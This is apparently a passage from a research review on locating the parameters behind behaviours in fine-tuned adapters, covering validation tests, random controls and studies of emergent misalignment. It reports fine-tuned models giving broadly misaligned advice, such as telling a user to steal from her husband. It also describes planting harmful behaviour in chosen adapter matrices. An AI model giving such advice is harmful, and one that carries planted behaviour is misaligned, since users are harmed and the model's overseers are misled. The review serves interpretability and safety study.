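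Another of their experiments uses a toy network with a known answer. The network must learn a sparse map from 128 inputs to 128 outputs, passing all the information through 16 dimensions. Its effective weight matrix is the product of a 128 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 128 matrix, the same structure as $BA$ in a rank-16 adapter. This product can't match the sparse map exactly, so it contains many nonzero entries, called interference weights, that correspond to nothing in the task. A low-rank $\Delta W$ may well contain them too, which is another reason not to judge its entries by size.

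Expected Gradients and the learned masks found the real connections far better than rankings based on weight size or on how often inputs and outputs were active together. All of these gradient-based methods were also close to perfect at identifying the weights that mattered when removed one at a time. When many weights were removed together, the learned mask trained with the Adam optimiser gave the best results, and with some of the interference gone, the network had a lower loss than with all its weights in place. In this toy network, at least, low-compute gradient scores were good enough for predicting the effects of single deletions, and the learned ranking had an advantage only for joint ones.

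## Testing whether the located parameters matter

A gradient score predicts the effect of removing a parameter, so the obvious way to check a list of top-scoring parameters is to remove them and measure the behaviour. That check alone is too easy to pass, because deleting the whole adapter also stops the behaviour, and deleting a large random part of it may too. A convincing localisation has to pass several tests, and each of the adapter studies below ran only some of them.

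### What a localisation should pass

Let $h$ be the rate of harmful answers in text that the model writes freely, and let $S$ be the selected parameters. Two fractions describe what happens when $S$ is missing and when $S$ is alone:

$$N(S) = \frac{h(\text{full}) - h(\text{full without } S)}{h(\text{full}) - h(\text{off})}, \qquad R(S) = \frac{h(S \text{ only}) - h(\text{off})}{h(\text{full}) - h(\text{off})}.$$

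$N(S)$ is close to 1 if removing $S$ stops the behaviour, and $R(S)$ is close to 1 if $S$ reproduces it with the rest of the adapter off. Suppose a model answers 40% of the test prompts harmfully with its adapter on and none with it off. If removing $S$ lowers the rate to 10%, then $N(S) = 0.75$. If $S$ alone gives a rate of 12%, then $R(S) = 0.3$. Most of the harm therefore depends on $S$, but much of it also requires other parts of the adapter. Reporting only $N(S)$ would hide this.

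#### Other abilities

The removal test needs to be paired with a test of the model's other abilities. A model with every weight restored to its original value would pass the removal test, but it would also lose everything useful it learned in fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment by Arora and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.0 on school maths, even with a prompt designed to make it act like an assistant, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81.0.

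Testing one ability is not enough, because resetting weights can damage some abilities and spare others. When Arora and colleagues reset the 1% of weights that expected gradients ranked highest, the model's score on general-knowledge questions barely moved, from 69.1 to 67.8, but its instruction following collapsed. In a smaller 1-billion-parameter model, resetting the top 2% cut the maths score from 29.5 to 10.5 and the knowledge score from 43.6 to 32.6. Using their learned mask to change the same number of weights left the scores at 28.5 and 43.6.

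For a harmful adapter, the list should include whatever the adapter was supposed to teach, such as correct medical answers in the right format. It should also include a check that the answers are still coherent, because a model that writes gibberish has a harm rate of zero.

#### A matched random control

Even a selection that passes all of these tests may owe nothing to the scores, since many other selections of the same size might pass too. A matched random control checks this. The experimenter draws the same number of parameters at random from the same pool, runs the same tests, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $m$ random selections do at least as well as the scored one, the p-value is

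$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

so 99 random selections are enough to reach $p = 0.01$.

How closely a random control should match the scored selection depends on the claim being tested. A control that matches only the total number of parameters tests the whole selection, including which matrices it favours. A stricter control draws the same number from each matrix as the scored selection did. If removing the scored parameters has more effect than the first control but not the second, the scores identify the right matrices but not the right entries within them. Removing a random selection that contains much less of $\Delta W$ will nearly always have less effect, as with the random directions in the study by Sato and colleagues, so it is worth adding a control that removes an update of similar size.

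Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, compared a gradient-based choice of layers to retrain with every alternative of the same size, although in a small image classifier and not in an adapter. The network has seven groups of layers. Pasichnyk computed gradients on the images the network got wrong, retrained the three groups with the largest gradients, and fixed a net 7 of 453 errors. An earlier version of the paper had presented this kind of result as evidence that gradients show which layers to repair. Pasichnyk then tried all 35 possible choices of three groups. The gradient-based choice came 11th, so a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The best choice fixed a net 18 errors and included a group that ranked sixth of seven by gradient.

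The gradients were somewhat useful. Retraining sets of groups that included the top-ranked one fixed 6.2 errors on average, while retraining sets without it added 1.4. Retraining the three lowest-ranked groups added 14 errors. Comparing the top three only with the bottom three would therefore have looked like a clear success, so the control has to be a random set of groups rather than the lowest-ranked ones.

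#### Held-out prompts and new seeds

The prompts in the final test should differ from those used for scoring in both wording and subject, because a location found with a single template may be specific to that template. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, used causal tracing, a method that restores activations after disturbing the input, to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It located the fact at layer 16 for one phrasing, layer 12 for a second and layer 20 for a third.

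A stricter test is to retrain the adapter from a different random seed, score it again and check whether the same locations rank highest. Each run starts from a different random $A$, so a rank component in one run has no counterpart in another. The comparison has to use units with a fixed meaning in the base model, such as layers, matrices or the rows that feed particular neurons. If the locations differ between runs but each run's own selection passes the other tests, the method works but there is no single location to report.

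### The self-report study

Atkinson and colleagues asked whether a model that accurately describes its own preferences uses the same adapter parameters to describe them and to act on them. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training data contained only choices and never stated the preferences.

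After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. But when asked how much weight it gave to each attribute, the model gave answers that had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. By step 3,000, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report anything.

The team froze both checkpoints and trained a small rank-2 adapter on top of each, for one new character at a time. This gave 32 pairs of adapters, with the same data, settings and starting values within each pair. They kept only the pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the adapter on the later checkpoint reported its preferences accurately. They call the accurate adapters faithful and the others unfaithful.

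#### Comparing the scores on two tasks

They then scored every row of each adapter with integrated gradients, once on prompts that ask for a choice and once on prompts that ask for a report. To compare the two lists of scores $a$ and $a'$, they used the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{a \cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|},$$

which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful adapters, the scores for both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, the scores for reports also peaked there, but the scores for choices peaked at layer 49.

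The selection of pairs doesn't seem to explain the result. With ten randomly chosen pairs and no selection criteria, the difference was 0.21, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.33.

The two groups overlap, however. The standard deviation was 0.26 among faithful adapters and 0.10 among unfaithful ones, so a faithful adapter one standard deviation below its group's average scores 0.08, the same as the unfaithful average. A high similarity is reasonable evidence that an adapter is faithful, but a low one is weak evidence either way. Atkinson and colleagues therefore claim to distinguish only groups of adapters, not individual ones.

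Another problem is that every faithful adapter used the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. The team therefore looked at the 100 original characters on the earlier checkpoint, whose faithfulness varied. Similarity and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.197 (interval 0.006 to 0.375), which is in the expected direction but accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

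#### Switching on the top matrices

So far these are only scores. To test them causally, Atkinson and colleagues ranked an adapter's matrices by their total score on one task, switched on the top $k$, set the others to zero and measured the behaviour on the other task. With $f$ for the full model's predictions, $f_k$ for those with $k$ matrices on and $f_0$ for those with the small adapter off, the recovered share of the adapter's effect is

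$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_k)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, f_0)}.$$

Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share. This is a demanding version of the held-out test because the scores came from a different task, not just different prompts.

The factor of 8 to 12 compares faithful adapters with unfaithful ones, though, and testing a localisation requires comparing the scored matrices with random ones. Atkinson and colleagues did include a random baseline, and even randomly chosen matrices recovered more of the effect in faithful adapters than in unfaithful ones. They read this as another sign that faithful adapters share weights between the tasks, but it also means that part of the gap between the groups is not due to the ranking. The random matrices also match the scored ones in number but not necessarily in size, because an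 adapter on an MLP matrix has more parameters than one on a key matrix.

The experiment tests sufficiency but not necessity, and tests of unrelated abilities would have shown whether the selected matrices do anything else.

The team also tested the role of early layers by restricting which layers could be trained. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, an adapter on every layer never learned to report faithfully. Adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers did much better. Adapters on only the later layers didn't, which rules out the explanation that smaller adapters are simply more faithful. In this case a hypothesis about location correctly predicted where training would work, though such predictions sometimes fail.

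### The forgetting study

Sun, Zhou and colleagues studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns new ones. They trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in a row (code, medical questions, legal questions, maths and creative writing) with 500 examples each. Only a small share of the adapter's entries could change. The question was whether choosing those entries by gradient reduces forgetting. The team computed absolute gradients on 64 general instructions before training started, and kept the selection fixed through all five tasks. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on the first four tasks,

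$$\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(\mathcal{L}_j^{\text{end}} - \mathcal{L}_j^{\text{learned}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j^{\text{learned}}$ is the loss on task $j$ just after training on it and $\mathcal{L}_j^{\text{end}}$ is the loss after all five tasks.

#### Correcting an unequal pool

Before training, the gradient of $A$ is zero, so the 10% of adapter entries with the largest gradients all lie in $B$. If these entries are compared with a random 10% of the whole adapter, which is spread over both matrices, any difference in forgetting could come from the choice of entries or from the choice of matrix.

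Sun, Zhou and colleagues removed the difference in two steps, first by drawing the random entries from $B$ alone and then by making the numbers equal as well:

| Gradient selection | Random selection | Seeds | Loss increase, gradient | Loss increase, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,993,357 entries, all in $B$ | 2,993,357 entries from $A$ and $B$ | 5 | 0.437 | 0.428 |
| 2,993,357 entries, all in $B$ | 1,651,508 entries of $B$ | 7 | 0.409 | 0.338 |
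| 1,651,508 entries of $B$ | 1,651,508 entries of $B$ | 7 | 0.449 | 0.294 |

In the matched comparison, random selection led to less forgetting than the other method with all seven seeds, although the unequal comparison had suggested that the two were equivalent. If the methods were equally good, all seven seeds would agree in this way less than 2% of the time. Random selection also led to less forgetting with all four seeds on another model, Phi-2, where the difference was 0.115, compared with 0.155 on the first model.

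Only results within the same row can be safely compared, because the same method with the same seed gave results that differed by up to 0.12 between sessions, for reasons the team couldn't determine. They therefore ran both methods in the same session each time and analysed only the differences. If an ablation study compares a new result with a number from an old run, this drift could easily be mistaken for an effect.

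The gradient selection did worse even though it learned more. Just after training on a task, its loss was lower than the random selection's in all 35 combinations of seed and task. It then forgot more of what it had learned. At the end, its average loss on the four earlier tasks was 0.08 higher, in six of seven seeds, but this result is less robust than the first and loses statistical significance when certain single seeds are left out. About four fifths of the difference in forgetting came from the medical questions, and there was no reliable difference on the legal ones.

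The gradient selection also favoured certain matrices, especially the attention-output matrices, where it took 29% of the entries. To test whether this concentration caused the forgetting, the team spread the same number of entries evenly over the matrices. In three of four seeds, the loss increased by about as much as with the gradient selection, so concentration is probably not the main cause, but four seeds are too few to be sure.

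When the 64 scoring examples came from the five training tasks instead of general instructions, about a quarter of the selected entries changed, but the loss increase moved only from 0.491 to 0.495. This resembles the result in Kim's adapters, where pruning different components did similar damage. Anyone interpreting the individual entries would have to explain why about a quarter of them could be swapped for others with so little effect.

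#### The accuracy result

Loss only approximates what a user would notice, so Sun, Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks, which cover medical and legal questions. On average, the gradient selection retained 0.94 percentage points more accuracy than the random one. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.91 to +4.80, so the true difference could favour either method.

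The team had decided in advance to call the random selection no worse in practice if the data ruled out a disadvantage of 4 points. The interval reaches 4.80, so the data don't rule that out. Results for individual seeds ranged from −6.98 to +6.00, and the team estimates that it would take about twenty seeds to bring the uncertainty below ±2 points. The random selection forgets less as measured by loss, but nobody yet knows which method forgets less as measured by correct answers. Task order also matters, since loss rose by only about 0.11 for every masking method in a single run with the tasks reversed.

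### Choosing what to train and explaining what was trained

The forgetting study leaves open whether gradients can locate a behaviour in a finished adapter, because its scores came from an untrained adapter and from data unrelated to the five tasks. In an untrained adapter, a large gradient marks an entry through which training can change the loss quickly. That plausibly explains both halves of the result, because entries that let the adapter learn quickly are also easy for the next task to overwrite. In a finished adapter, the weights have their final values, and the test is how removing some of them changes a metric for one particular behaviour. No training follows the removal, so later updates can't compensate for a bad choice of weights or undo the effect of a good one.

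The study is still highly relevant to localisation because of its control. A score computed on a trained adapter may also favour $B$ over $A$, or some matrices over others, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A random control drawn from the whole adapter would then hide or exaggerate how useful the scores are in the same way.

Other work on choosing what to train also gives mixed results. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against static localisation, which fixes the location before further training changes the model, and reports that an alternative called future mechanistic localisation works better and more consistently. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections of AI agents to locate the layers behind the agents' failures, then compared training only those layers with training all layers (3.3 million versus 15 million parameters in a Qwen model). It fixed its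 criteria for success before any run. Across five model families, training only the located layers helped only some of the time. Two rules for predicting when it would help, one of them based on the depth of the located layers, failed on new families.

### Localisation and editing

Researchers often check a localisation by editing the located parameters and seeing whether the behaviour changes as intended. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this is weaker evidence than it seems. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the words that name its subject, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

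Next they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix. They repeated this at nine layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most at the layers where restoring the activations had the largest effect.

The study did not find that edits worked better where localisation was stronger. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, facts with stronger localisation were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

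Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for the localisation to explain. But this can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and the localisation added at most 3.2 percentage points.

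A suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. An edit at one layer can override information that the model assembles at others. The best place to edit a fact is therefore poor evidence of where the model carries it.

Retraining the located parameters of a harmful adapter until the harm disappears doesn't confirm that those parameters caused it, because retraining other parameters might have worked equally well. The experiment therefore has to retrain some other parameters for comparison. Deleting the located parameters is a better test because it adds nothing that could suppress harm originating elsewhere, although it can still damage the model's general performance.

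#### The link varies by model

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the strength of the relationship between localisation and editing success can differ between models. They studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. For each model, they measured the rank correlation between how strongly each range of layers contributed to recalling facts and how well edits worked there. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA-8B but only 0.33 for Dream-7B. In Dream, the contribution to recall fell off after the early and middle layers, but edits remained effective in later layers.

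Park and Jo compared causal tracing with two other localisation methods, and both agreed with it. Multiplying each MLP output by its gradient gave scores with a rank correlation with causal tracing of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Replacing MLP outputs with zeros gave correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. So the weak link between localisation and editing success in Dream isn't due to bad localisation, and agreement among several localisation methods doesn't predict where an edit will work.

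The correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result because the two studies correlated different things. Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared ranges of layers, while Hase and colleagues tested whether individual facts that are strongly localised at a layer are also easier to edit there. The averages of two quantities can be correlated across layers even if the quantities are unrelated across individual facts. Similarly, in an adapter study, scores averaged over many harmful prompts may identify a good layer overall without explaining any particular harmful answer.

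### Planted ground truth

All of these tests compare one measurement with another, because nobody knows in advance where a trained network stores a behaviour. An alternative is to put the behaviour in a known place and check whether the method finds it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built the INJ benchmark this way in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They injected a new piece of information into only a small subset of a model's weights, so they knew exactly which weights a method should find. Their code covers four models, from the small GPT-2 to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

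A second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the models memorised during pretraining, whose location is unknown. It switches off the neurons a method has identified and measures how far this deletes the memorised text. DEL complements INJ, where the location is known but the memory is artificial. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the results as showing that the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but that switching those neurons off often affects other memorised texts too. A method can therefore find the right neurons and still fail the test that other behaviour should survive.

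The design also applies to adapters. One could train an adapter for most of a model's matrices on harmless examples, such as good medical advice, and freeze it. One would then train new adapter matrices on bad advice for a few of the matrices that the first adapter skipped, starting with $B = 0$ as usual. Switching off the new adapter matrices restores the harmless model exactly, so they are necessary for the harm by construction. They may not be sufficient, because the bad advice could rely on medical knowledge in the first adapter, so sufficiency has to be measured.

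Scoring all the matrices together would then show how many of the planted ones rank at the top. With 11 planted matrices out of 224, a random list of 11 would contain about 0.5 planted matrices on average, so finding eight or nine among the 11 highest-scoring matrices would be a clear success. Planting in whole matrices or layers is safer than planting in individual rank components, which depend on how the update is factored.

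A planted behaviour is easier to find than a natural one in at least one respect, because it is confined to the parameters the experimenter chose. Ordinary fine-tuning can spread a behaviour over many layers or store it more than once. Planting the same behaviour in one, five and then twenty layers would show how quickly a method's accuracy falls as the behaviour spreads.

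## What has been located in emergently misaligned models

Experimenters can be sure where a behaviour is located only if they put it there. Some of the clearest evidence on emergent misalignment comes from adapters with few parameters to search. Work on larger adapters mostly scores activations or base weights. An exception is the learned masks of Arora and colleagues, which score rows of a misaligned adapter's own update. Applying results about activations or base weights to adapter parameters takes an extra step, which can fail.

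To measure emergent misalignment, most of these studies ask the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The training data is typically bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, with about 6,000 examples of each.

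### The smallest adapters that misalign a model

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with an adapter in only one of its 64 layers. They tried layers 21, 31, 41 and 51 separately, at ranks 4 and 32. Adapters in layers 21 and 41 caused a lot of broad misalignment, those in layer 31 a moderate amount and those in layer 51 essentially none. Rank 32 generally had a stronger effect than rank 4. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, and the one in layer 21 sometimes made it write code that nobody had asked for.

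An adapter in a single layer can therefore be enough to produce misalignment. Layers 21 and 41 both work, so neither is necessary. The experiment shows where training can install the behaviour, but training an adapter on all the layers may well install it somewhere else.

The same researchers checked whether each adapter did anything more than add one fixed vector to the activations. They measured how the adapter shifted activations at its own layer on an unrelated task, averaged the most consistent shifts, and added the average to the activations of the original model. This produced similar misaligned answers, but only after they had multiplied the vector by 150 at layer 21, by 35 at layer 31 and by 20 at layer 41. By then the answers were less coherent than those of the fine-tuned models. A single direction thus reproduces part of what a one-layer adapter does. (None of this involved gradient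 attribution. The experimenters fixed the location in advance and compared activations.)

#### Nine rank-1 adapters

A rank-1 adapter changes the output of its matrix in only one direction. If $b$ is its column and $a$ its row, it adds $s\,(a \cdot x_t)\, b$ to that output at token $t$. One can think of $a$ as a condition and $b$ as the response to it.

Another team trained rank-1 adapters on bad medical advice, placing them on the MLP output matrices of nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a rank-32 adapter on all seven types of matrix in all 48 layers. The smaller setup therefore produced more than half as much misalignment with nine rank components instead of 10,752.

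To test whether the nine adapters all did the same thing, the team sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were aligned and whether the subject was medical. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish each pair of groups using the nine values of $a \cdot x_t$. Accuracy was above 60% for every pair. It was highest, at 69%, for aligned against misaligned medical answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

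To reduce noise, the team retrained the regressions on only the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. They measured a token's importance by the gradient of the KL divergence between the two models with respect to the token's embedding. They used these gradients only to select tokens, not to score adapter parameters. They later found that a stronger penalty on the regression coefficients worked almost as well.

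Only two of the nine adapters had coefficients that weren't close to zero for telling medical misaligned answers from non-medical ones. Six others had substantial coefficients for telling aligned from misaligned answers on other subjects. The team concluded that the two adapters carry misalignment specific to medicine and that the six carry general misalignment.

A regression coefficient shows only that an adapter is more active in one kind of answer than in another, and accuracies of 60 to 70% are modest. The team therefore also steered the model with subsets of the adapters and looked at its answers. The results supported the split because some adapters induced specifically medical misalignment, while others induced general misalignment.

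Nine components have only 512 subsets, so one could measure the rate of misalignment for each. That would show whether this division into two and six explains the behaviour better than the alternatives. If it does, that is another reason not to score such a model on medical prompts alone.

### Why an adapter's direction can differ from the activation direction

The Qwen2.5-14B study also looked for misalignment in the activations. At each layer, it averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones to get a direction $d$. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the original model at one middle layer caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. Removing each layer's $d$ from the nine-adapter model lowered its misalignment from 11.25% to 0%. Removing a direction taken from that model also lowered misalignment in a model with a rank-32 adapter trained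 on extreme sports, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

A single rank-1 adapter was enough to misalign the model, but its $b$ was barely aligned with the $d$ of the same layer. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, which is tiny but above chance. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$ in magnitude.

Two directions can be perpendicular and still have the same effect on behaviour. For example, if the gradient of the behaviour metric with respect to the residual stream is $g = (1, 1)$, then the directions $b = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$ have zero cosine similarity, but adding either one raises the metric by 1. The effect of $b$ depends on $g \cdot b$, which cannot be inferred from $b \cdot d$.

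The team found evidence for two explanations. One is that $b$ and $d$ share a relevant part but each also contains a lot of noise. Removing $d$ from $b$ lowered misalignment by 30%, while removing $d$ from the whole residual stream at the same layer lowered it by 76%. Because the cosine between $b$ and $d$ is 0.04, the part removed from $b$ has only about 0.16% of its squared length, yet it accounts for nearly a third of $b$'s effect.

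The other explanation is that different directions have similar effects later in the model, as in the example. When the team added $b$ and $d$ separately to the original model, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that for random vectors.

Choosing adapter parameters by how closely they match a known misalignment direction would therefore have missed this adapter. Gradients of a behaviour metric avoid this particular mistake because backpropagation accounts for the later layers.

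#### Blocking the direction in activations and in weights

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar gap by intervening during training, also with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects.

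Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the directions from the weight gradients instead, so that the matrices couldn't learn to write along them, left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The matrices evidently learned to write in other directions that had the same result.

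The two experiments differ both in where the filter was placed and in which matrices had adapters. The first trained adapters on seven types of matrix, and the second on only the two that write to the residual stream. The successful intervention was also far from precise, because it eliminated the narrow bad advice as well, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

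A test on finished adapters supports the same conclusion. Nadaf took three published misaligned adapters and subtracted the part of the weight update that lay along these directions. This part made up about 0.3% of the update, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.

#### Directions that don't transfer

The activation direction also depends on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, which gave a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.28%. These two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.04, compared with 0.77 for the directions from medical and financial advice.

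The agreement between the medical, financial and sports adapters may be partly due to format, since all three datasets consist of people asking for advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

They also found that answers tended to be less harmful the further their prompts were from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with this distance, measured in the original model's activations. Someone who computes an adapter's gradient scores only on prompts that reliably produce harmful answers will therefore mostly pick prompts that resemble the training data, and the scores may provide little information about prompts further away.

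### Base weights that harmful answers depend on

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the most direct use of gradient scores on individual parameters, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored the ordinary weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, not adapter parameters. Each score is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss on the answer, with the sign kept, averaged over harmful answers. They selected the weights with the most negative scores, because removing these should make the harmful answers less likely.

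They excluded weights that also ranked high on ordinary instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done, to spare useful ones. This second ranking used absolute values, because a weight with a strong effect on ordinary tasks is worth keeping whether that effect is positive or negative. For Llama, they selected the top 0.004% of weights on harmful answers, then excluded any in the top 0.07% on ordinary instructions.

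#### Complying with harmful requests

The team first applied this to harmful requests, using answers each model gave after its refusals had been disabled. Setting about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters to zero made the models much less able to comply. In one test, each request followed 256 invented examples of compliance. Harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.286 to 0.021 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.240 to 0.013 for the larger one, but only from 0.425 to 0.239 for Llama.

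Two controls support the ranking. Removing the next-ranked weights did not have the same effect, and neither did removing random weights of similar size, drawn in the same numbers from the same matrices. Removing weights with the opposite sign made the models more harmful. Other abilities mostly survived, although instruction following got worse, partly because the models refused too often.

Orgad and colleagues call the weights necessary but not sufficient for harmful output, because a model that keeps only those weights can't produce language at all. The weights aren't strictly necessary, though, since fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful output. The models had apparently kept the knowledge and learned another way to use it during fine-tuning.

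The selected weights were few but spread out. The team looked for a run of consecutive layers where removing the selected weights worked as well as removing them from every layer. Five to seven layers were enough for the weights behind refusal. For the weights behind harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. A search that ranks whole layers could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on very few weights.

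#### Pruning before fine-tuning

For emergent misalignment, the team changed the order and removed weights before the harmful training. They divided each dataset of 6,000 examples into 5,000 for training and 1,000 for scoring, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on the 5,000 examples.
2. The fine-tuned model answered the 1,000 held-out prompts.
3. They scored the weights on those answers and set the selected ones to zero in the original model.
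4. They fine-tuned this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and measured its misalignment.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it also fell outside the subject of the training data. Otherwise, bad investment advice from a model trained on bad investment advice would have counted as broad harm.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for all three models and all three datasets. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, the unpruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, advised her to steal from him to gain leverage. After the same training, the pruned model suggested a couples' therapist.

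The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. A judge's ratings of how strongly answers to the scoring prompts showed it were about the same with and without pruning. This check matters because a model that learned nothing from the training would also have shown no emergent misalignment.

Random weights of matching size did not reduce misalignment. The weights behind compliance with harmful requests reduced it only occasionally and by much less. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' earlier finding that lost refusal and emergent misalignment are different behaviours.

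In most cases, removing weights selected on one dataset also reduced misalignment from training on another. The selected sets overlapped more with each other than with weights for answering trivia questions. The transfer results are more convincing than the results within one dataset, where the team had chosen the cut-offs to minimise misalignment on that same dataset. However, all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the transfer would extend to insecure code. Removing weights sometimes had side effects. The 14-billion-parameter model became noticeably worse at coding without the weights selected on extreme sports.

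Because the pruning came before fine-tuning, the experiment shows which base weights fine-tuning relied on to spread the behaviour. A finished adapter could make its largest harmful changes at different entries. Finding those requires scoring $\Delta W$ and ablating the adapter while leaving the base weights intact.

### Attention heads that three adapters share

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three separate rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice. They used activation patching to test whether the misalignment involved the same attention heads in all three. They didn't use gradients for attribution or score adapter parameters.

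For each adapter, a misalignment direction was computed at layer 23 from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Each of the 368 attention heads in the 23 earlier layers (16 per layer) was then tested by running the original model with that head's output replaced by its output from the fine-tuned model. The head's score was the resulting increase in cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the prompt and the misalignment direction.

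Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for every adapter. If each adapter's top five were drawn at random from all 368 heads, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. The top heads all lay in layers 17 to 22, close to where the score was measured, so a fairer comparison draws only from the 96 heads in those layers. The expected number is then still only about 0.014.

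The behavioural test went in the opposite direction. While the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, full adapter | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
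| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

If the original model's rate is close to zero, the five heads account for about 0.41, 0.75 and 0.73 of the misalignment, measured as $N(S)$. Coherence did not fall, so the model wasn't simply breaking down. For each adapter, the selected heads beat all ten random sets, but with only ten sets the p-value can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09. The rates come from just nine prompts, with 16 answers each.

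Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads were sufficient by measuring activations rather than behaviour. Patching all five heads into the original model produced about 22% of the full shift towards the misalignment direction for the medical adapter, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. The medical heads were the weakest on both tests.

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. On fixed pairs of answers, another model's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the original effect on the preference for the misaligned answer. The heads thus seem to function similarly across the three models, at least when the models share a base. The three runs also used the same optimiser seed. If the adapters started from the same random $A$, that could explain some of the agreement. Repeating the runs with new seeds would settle this.

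Haseeb and Tahir point out that these heads needn't contain the parameters responsible, because replacing a head's output also removes the effects of adapters in earlier layers. The cosine similarity used for scoring is differentiable, so backpropagating from it to the adapter could show whether the parameters with the highest attribution scores are in layers 18 and 21 or in earlier layers.

### Tracing misaligned answers to features

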